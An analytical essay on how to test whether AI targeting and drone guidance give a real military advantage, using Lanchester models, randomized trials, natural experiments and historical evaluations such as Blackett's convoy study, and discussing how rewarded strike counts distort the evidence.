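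In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. No AI was involved, and investigators blamed the overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such disasters often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks that AI that copies existing military tasks could speed up this kind of error, and that armies rarely ask companies for features that would prevent it.

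Palantir's chief technology officer credited AI with making the whole Iran operation more productive, but by October he was disputing Maven's role in the school strike, as Prior reported. Both statements could be true if Maven handled only some of the first day's 1,000 targets, but then it shouldn't get credit for all of them.

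## What evidence would show a real military advantage from AI?

A modest military advantage from AI would be hard to see in the results of a war, which is one reason exaggerated claims about it last so long. A good test starts by estimating how big the effect could be, because the size determines where to look for it and how many attacks the test must include.

### How large an effect to expect

Lanchester's model of attrition leads to a rule called the square law. Suppose one side has A soldiers who each disable α enemies a day, and the other has B soldiers who each disable β. Then A falls by βB a day and B falls by αA, so αA² − βB² stays the same throughout the fight. If an army's fighting strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, the stronger side still has soldiers when the other has none. Doubling an army's effectiveness doubles its fighting strength, but doubling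 its numbers quadruples it, because a bigger army does more damage and also loses a smaller share of its soldiers with each casualty.

Suppose drones cause 80 percent of the enemy's losses. OSW's *Game of drones* (2025), from a Warsaw research institute, gave that figure as the top of its range for Russian casualties. Suppose also that 10 percent of the drones have AI, which triples their hits. For every 100 soldiers the enemy lost before, it now loses 20 to other weapons, 72 to ordinary drones and 24 to AI drones, or 116 in all. The army using the drones is 16 percent more effective. The square root of 1.16 is about 1.08, so the gain is worth about 8 percent more troops. If half the drones had AI, the enemy would lose 180, and the gain would be worth about 34 percent more troops.

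The advantage cancels if the enemy fits the same software to the same share of its drones.

Even the larger gain might not decide a battle. Under the square law, 2,000 defenders facing 3,000 attackers need to be 2.25 times as effective to hold them off. AI on half their drones would make them only 1.8 times as effective, but AI on all of them would raise that to 2.6 times, which is enough.

The smaller gain would be almost impossible to detect in casualty figures, because the Ukrainian General Staff's monthly counts of Russian losses vary by much more than 16 percent.

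The square law suits armies whose soldiers can all see and shoot at each other, so it poorly describes the thinly held front in Ukraine. Drone pilots there spend much of their time looking for targets, and the more enemy soldiers there are, the easier they are to find. Lanchester's linear law, in which strength is effectiveness times numbers without squaring, fits that kind of fighting better. Under the linear law, the gains in the example would be worth 16 and 80 percent more troops instead of 8 and 34 percent. The real values are probably somewhere in between. An army limited by its supply of drones can't get the same gains by adding soldiers, so the troop figures are only a way of judging the size of the gains.

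*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) points out that the basic model also assumes two isolated forces without reinforcements. Russia and Ukraine both recruit constantly. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) tested the equations on the Battle of Kursk in 1943. In the early phase, the standard version's figure for German strength was off by about 7 percent, and a modified version's was off by less than half a percent. Fitting a curve to a past battle is much easier than predicting a battle, so the law is useful for little more than rough estimates.

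### Switching the software on and off at random

The most reliable test would fit the same AI guidance module to every drone in a single unit. For each mission, the commander would choose the target and crew as usual, and a sealed draw would then determine whether the module was on. Because nobody would know the result beforehand, AI-guided drones could get easier targets or better pilots only by chance.

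The test would need few flights if the largest claims are right. A unit would need about 33 flights with the software and 33 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 15 to 45 percent. Detecting a rise from 30 to 35 percent would take about 1,400 of each. Ukraine flies about 25,000 drones a day, so it makes that many flights, 2,800 in total, in about three hours.

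Crews could spoil the test by cancelling missions when the draw left the module off, so the unit would have to count every mission from the moment of the draw, including those that never flew. Pilots would also know whether the module was on and might fly more carefully without it. The unit should film hits from a second drone in case the first loses its video.

VoxEU's *Nation building through foreign intervention* points out that assigning drone strikes at random would be unethical. This test differs because the commander would already have chosen the target, and the draw would decide only how the drone was guided. Ukrainians could still die if a drone without the software missed a tank that the software would have helped it hit. That objection is weaker while guidance modules are scarce, because some drones have to fly without them anyway and a lottery is a fair way to allocate them.

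A larger trial could add a group of fibre-optic drones, record each pilot's experience and repeat the draw every few months to see whether the software's advantage lasts. No army has published a trial like this.

### Brigades that get the software at different times

Randomly choosing which drones get AI can't show whether it helps a brigade hold its ground. For that, researchers could compare brigades that receive the software at different times, since armies rarely equip everyone at once. Suppose a brigade's hits rise from 100 a week to 160 after it receives the software, while those of a similar brigade still waiting for it rise from 100 to 140. About 40 of the first brigade's 60 extra weekly hits would have happened anyway, so the software's effect is about 20. This comparison, which economists call "difference-in-differences", requires delivery dates and good records from before each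 delivery.

Comparing a brigade that has the software with one that doesn't also assumes that both would otherwise have changed in the same way. This is a problem if the best brigades get the software first, which Ukraine's points scheme makes more likely because units that report more hits can buy more equipment. Success would then lead to getting the software as well as result from it. The enemy can also move its attacks to a weaker neighbouring brigade without the software. That brigade would then do worse than before, which would make the software look more effective than it is.

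Štěpán Mikula and Fabio Sabatini's *The Cost of Industrial Destruction* (2026) studies Ukraine's long-range drone campaign by comparing 29 large Russian refineries, 22 of which Ukraine hit between June 2022 and May 2026. It uses the light that satellites detected around each refinery at night as a sign of economic activity. After a refinery's first verified hit, light fell by about 30 percent between half a kilometre and one kilometre from its centre, and by 15 to 18 percent within five kilometres. At 25 kilometres the effect was small. The light closest to the refineries hadn't recovered a year later.

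Two checks make the result more convincing. Refineries hadn't been getting darker before Ukraine hit them, and 106 other targets deep in Russia, such as military sites and power stations, showed no comparable fall in light. But a darker refinery may not be producing less fuel, since managers might dim a site to hide it from the next attack. Mikula and Sabatini also don't assess whether the campaign was strategically effective. They study drone strikes in general, so their results don't show what AI added, but they do show that this kind of research is possible during the war.

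### Sudden changes from outside

Sometimes an event unrelated to the fighting changes how much an army uses a weapon. *Gone with the wind* (Mahmood and Jetter, 2023) uses changes in wind to study the effects of 420 American drone strikes in Pakistan between 2006 and 2016. Strong wind makes drones harder to fly but shouldn't otherwise affect whether militants attack, so the changes in violence after strikes on calm days show what the strikes caused. Mahmood and Jetter found that the strikes encouraged terrorism over the following days and weeks, and were responsible for up to 19 percent of all terror attacks in Pakistan in that period.

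Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, reproduced all of these results. That rules out calculation errors, but it can't prove that wind affects terrorism only through drones. Mikula and Sabatini also used wind as a second test of the refinery strikes. When the wind favoured an attack, the light around refineries rose at first, probably because of fires, but was lower about six months later.

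An even closer parallel to modern targeting software comes from the Vietnam War. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin studied a computer program that helped American planners choose where to bomb. It combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score from 1 to 5, but planners saw only the nearest whole number. Two hamlets that scored 2.49 and 2.51 were almost identical, but planners saw a 2 and a 3, and the one shown as a 2 was much more likely to be bombed.

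Bombing hamlets in Vietnam made things worse for the Americans. It increased the communist insurgents' military and political activity, which lowered the hamlet's next security score and made further bombing more likely. A program today could repeat this cycle if it treated the results of its own strikes as fresh evidence. Researchers could do the same kind of study on any software that scores targets and applies a cut-off, if the scores are kept. Israel's Lavender system reportedly scored people from 1 to 100, so they could compare what happened around people just above and just below the cut-off.

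Ukraine's Starlink restriction in February 2026 looks like a similar opportunity, but the evidence is less clear. The Insider reported 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 a day over the following week. But the average for January and February was about 180 a day, so 1 February was unusually high and most of the fall would probably have happened without the restriction.

Ukraine also regained ground. Litnarovych, in *Ukraine Makes Fastest Battlefield Gain in 2.5 Years*, put the gain at 201 square kilometres in a week, but The Insider also gave a more cautious figure of 49. A senior NATO official attributed the advance to Russian troops losing Starlink, according to Hancock (2026) in *Ukraine Advances in Zaporizhzhia After Russian Troops Lose Starlink Access*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* attributed what looks like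 the same gain, 78 square miles (about 202 square kilometres) in five days, largely to Ukraine using more drones.

The Carnegie Endowment reported that on 10 February, soon after the Starlink cutoff, Russia's internet censor slowed down Telegram, a messaging app that Russian soldiers relied on. After that date, the effects of the two disruptions are hard to separate. ISW judged the Ukrainian counterattacks to be tactical rather than strategic, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian Forces Press Local Counterattacks as Russian Assaults Slow After Starlink Cutoff*, so even a real effect may have been limited to individual battles.

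Researchers could learn more from the Starlink cut-off by comparing types of Russian drone. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reported that the cut-off was already hampering Russian strikes on Ukrainian supply lines. If drones that chose their own targets, such as the V2U, kept hitting trucks while those that had depended on Starlink stopped, software would have replaced the lost link. The comparison would require records of which drone made each strike.

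The Pentagon's break with Anthropic looks at first like a test of language models in headquarters. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief said in March that it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic tools then in use in operations in Iran. Janes' *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* reports that a Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that his service wouldn't use Claude in Maven, so the services may have changed models at different times.

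In September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

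Both men had reasons to play down the disruption, and neither gave a measurement. Even if Sankar was right, his claim could mean that the models were equally good or that none of them had mattered much. The Pentagon replaced one model with another, so the episode can't show what a headquarters would lose without any model. The heavy bombing ended in early April, probably before most of the switch. Users also had to learn the new model's weaknesses. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a researcher who expected them to keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. So a drop in quality in the first weeks could come from the switch itself.

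Comparing foggy days with clear ones is a poor test of drones in Ukraine because Russia deliberately attacks in fog and rain, according to *Russia turns to an old ally in its war against Ukrainian drones*. Days like 13 November therefore differ from clear ones in more than the number of drones flying. Thin fog could still be useful for comparing drones with and without AI on the same day. Trench Art reports that pilots of ordinary FPVs may have to get within about 50 feet of a vehicle to make out its shape in fog, and that AI-guided drones from a battalion in Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps can pick out vehicles in poor visibility. If the software makes no difference in those conditions, it is unlikely to make much difference in clear weather.

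Russian jamming has a similar problem to weather, because Russian troops put the most jammers around what they value most. Ukrainian jamming is closer to random. It brought down about 3 percent of sorties in Jajcay's team without warning, and the people switching on the jammers presumably weren't thinking about his targets. Comparing how AI-guided and ordinary drones fared in those moments would be a fairly clean test of what the software does when the link fails.

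### Matched engagements

Researchers can match similar attacks when they can't assign AI guidance at random or find a natural experiment. They would pair each AI-guided attack with an ordinary one on the same kind of target, in the same week and sector, over a similar distance, by an equally experienced crew. Matching crews by experience keeps researchers from mistaking the skill of better pilots for an effect of the software.

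The method fails when the attacks differ in some unrecorded way, such as how well the target was hidden. It also requires records of the misses, which armies are much less careful to keep.

Figures on losses are hard to interpret without matching. *A quantitative analysis of the effects of drone and counter-drone systems* (Mittal and Goetz, 2025) used visually confirmed losses from Ukraine and found that a side destroyed fewer enemy ground vehicles when it lost more drones. Strong jamming or a dug-in enemy could explain both results, though losing drones may well make an army less effective. The paper's measure also doesn't separate AI-guided drones from the rest. The before-and-after figures for Maven in Somalia are similarly hard to interpret, because the rules for strikes changed at about the same time as the software arrived.

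### Wargames and simulations

A simulation can run the same battle twice with one thing changed, which is impossible in a real war. Biddle's work on 73 Easting did this with thermal sights, and analysts could do it with guidance software. *Aggregate combat modeling using high-resolution simulation* (2026) uses a detailed simulation of a "meeting engagement", in which two moving forces run into each other, to build a simpler model of combat. Analysts can use such models to test whether a better hit rate would change a whole battle, but they have to supply the hit rate themselves. If they use the manufacturer's figure, the results will be biased in the manufacturer's favor.

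Wargames add human opponents who can adapt. A fair test would give the software to randomly chosen teams, tell their opponents about it and then swap sides. The main difficulty is that games are slow, so it is hard to play enough of them. If teams with AI won nine games out of ten and teams without it won five out of ten, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven even if the AI made no difference.

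Organisers may also want a particular result. In the Pentagon's Millennium Challenge exercise of 2002, a retired Marine general playing the enemy sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and limited what he could do next.

### What past evaluations overturned

Militaries have evaluated new methods properly before, and the results often contradicted what people had been certain of. During the Second World War, the physicist Patrick Blackett and his group of scientists went through British records and found that large convoys were safer from German submarines than small ones. Convoys averaging 32 ships had lost 2.5 percent of their ships, while those averaging 54 had lost only 1.1 percent. The Admiralty had believed that small convoys were safer and had banned convoys of more than 60 ships.

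Large convoys might have sailed on safer routes, so Blackett's group looked for a reason behind that correlation. It found that submarines were about as likely to spot a small convoy as a large one, and that a submarine that got past the escorts sank about the same number of ships either way. A convoy covering twice the area also has an edge only about 40 percent longer, so each escort protects more ships. The Admiralty then allowed larger convoys. A test of AI should look for the same kind of explanation, for example by checking whether the extra hits came in the last few hundred metres, where the software operates.

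The United States Strategic Bombing Survey sent more than a thousand people to study the effects of bombing on Germany and Japan. It found that German arms production kept rising until July 1944, when it was about three times as high as in early 1942, although commanders such as Britain's Arthur Harris had been confident that bombing would cripple German industry. Production might have risen even further without the bombs, and the survey found that later attacks on oil and transport did great damage. But tonnes dropped and buildings burned had been very poor guides to German factory output, which the investigators learned about from German records and from officials such as Albert Speer, the armaments minister.

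The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the secretary of the US Air Force commissioned in August 1991, examined the hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. Aircrews had reported destroying about 80. The survey found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed any, and concluded that many of the reported kills were probably decoys, fuel trucks or other vehicles that looked like launchers on the crews' sensors.

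Iraq's launches nevertheless fell from about five a day in the first ten days to about one a day afterwards, perhaps because the crews had to hide. The fall in Iranian missile launches in March 2026 could have the same explanation, so it doesn't prove that American forces destroyed the launchers. Software that recognises launchers can also mistake good decoys for them, and it would find the decoys faster than a pilot would.

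### Who has the data

Most of the records that could be used to answer these questions already exist, but their owners have reasons to keep them private, and none was designed for a fair test.

| Data | Who holds them | Why they mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian strike videos | Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1 | Units submit hits and earn equipment for them |
| Drone flight records | Brigades and manufacturers | Units keep them unevenly, and manufacturers sell the drones |
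| Visually confirmed equipment losses | Public, mainly through the website Oryx | They miss whatever nobody filmed, and most soldiers |
| Lists of strikes from news reports | ACLED, a conflict-monitoring organisation | One entry may be a single drone or a long bombardment |
| Maven logs | The Pentagon | They are secret, and cover only work done in Maven |

Oryx's records of equipment losses are the easiest evidence to use. *Linked Data on Geo-annotated Events and Use Cases* (2025) describes a public tracker that sorts them by country and date. The records probably overrepresent losses to drones, because drones, unlike artillery shells, can film the tanks they hit. They also don't show whether AI was involved.

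Ukraine's defence ministry opened battlefield data to partners for training AI in March 2026, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). The company Enabled Intelligence is to use 500,000 hours of drone video from the war, Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. The video could make drones much better at recognising vehicles, but it can't be used to measure how much more often they hit their targets unless it comes with a list of every launch, including the ones that failed.

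Maven's logs could be the most useful of these records. If they store what the software detected, what each analyst accepted and how long the review took, researchers could use them to test whether analysts who took longer caught more mistakes. But the military couldn't tell whether AI had helped choose the target in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, so someone would first have to link the logs to the strikes and the investigations that followed.

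### Rewarding a number

A measure becomes less reliable when people's careers or equipment depend on it. In Vietnam, the US Army judged its progress partly by the number of enemy dead, which gave officers a strong incentive to inflate the count and include civilians. The count kept rising while the war went badly. Only about 2 percent of the American generals who answered a postwar survey thought the body count had been a valid measure.

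Strike records can overstate military effect even when nobody lies. Suppose a crew has ten drones and can hit either eight abandoned trucks or three moving ones. If each truck earns the same points, the crew will choose the abandoned trucks, and its accurate record will look much better than its effect on the enemy. Software makes the abandoned trucks even easier to choose, because a stationary truck in the open is the simplest target for it to recognise. If developers then train the next model on videos of these strikes, it will get even better at hitting trucks the enemy has already abandoned.

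The Pentagon's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour carries the same risk. Headquarters staff can reach it by thinking less about each target, and the count would look the same.

Armies can reduce the problem without giving up rewards. They could award points for a complete record of every flight, whether or not the drone hit anything, and ask people outside the unit to check a random sample. They could also judge the software by evidence its users don't report, such as enemy radio traffic or truck counts from satellite images.

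### Results that would settle it at each level

Tests are less conclusive at the higher levels because there are fewer cases to compare. For example, Ukraine launches hundreds of thousands of drones a month, but there is only one war against Iran.

Meduza's *Panic in the rear* (2026) argues that the number of drones is a poor guide to who is winning a campaign. It suggests watching whether either side can use its drones to make sustained advances instead of 10-kilometre probes that stall when enemy reserves arrive. A defender could instead measure whether the enemy is losing soldiers faster than it replaces them. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them*, Ukraine's drone commander claimed that since the start of winter his drones had put at least 8,776 more Russians out of action than Russia had replaced. If Russia recruited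 about 29,000 soldiers a month for three months, overcounting its losses by 10 percent would be enough to erase that surplus.

The best available test for a whole war is whether the government met the aims it published beforehand, together with what the enemy's records later show about why the enemy gave in or held out.

| Level | Measure | Result that would favour a real advantage | Result that would count against it |
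|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Hits per drone launched, with AI switched on or off at random | The same crews hit far more often with AI, and still do a year later against troops who hide well | The gap closes within months, or fibre-optic drones do as well for the same money |
| Battle | Loss-exchange ratio and ground held, in brigades with AI and brigades still waiting for it | Results improve after each delivery, whenever it happens | The brigades were already improving, or the enemy just attacks their neighbours |
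| Campaign | Ground gained per casualty, and enemy losses compared with replacements | Advances continue after reserves arrive, or enemy attacks fade first where AI is most common | The front changes just as much where AI is rare, or the gain ends once the enemy has the same software |
| War | Aims that the government stated in advance | The government meets them sooner or at lower cost than forecasts that left out AI, and enemy records point to what the AI did | The number of targets struck keeps rising but the aims remain unmet, or enemy records point to other causes |
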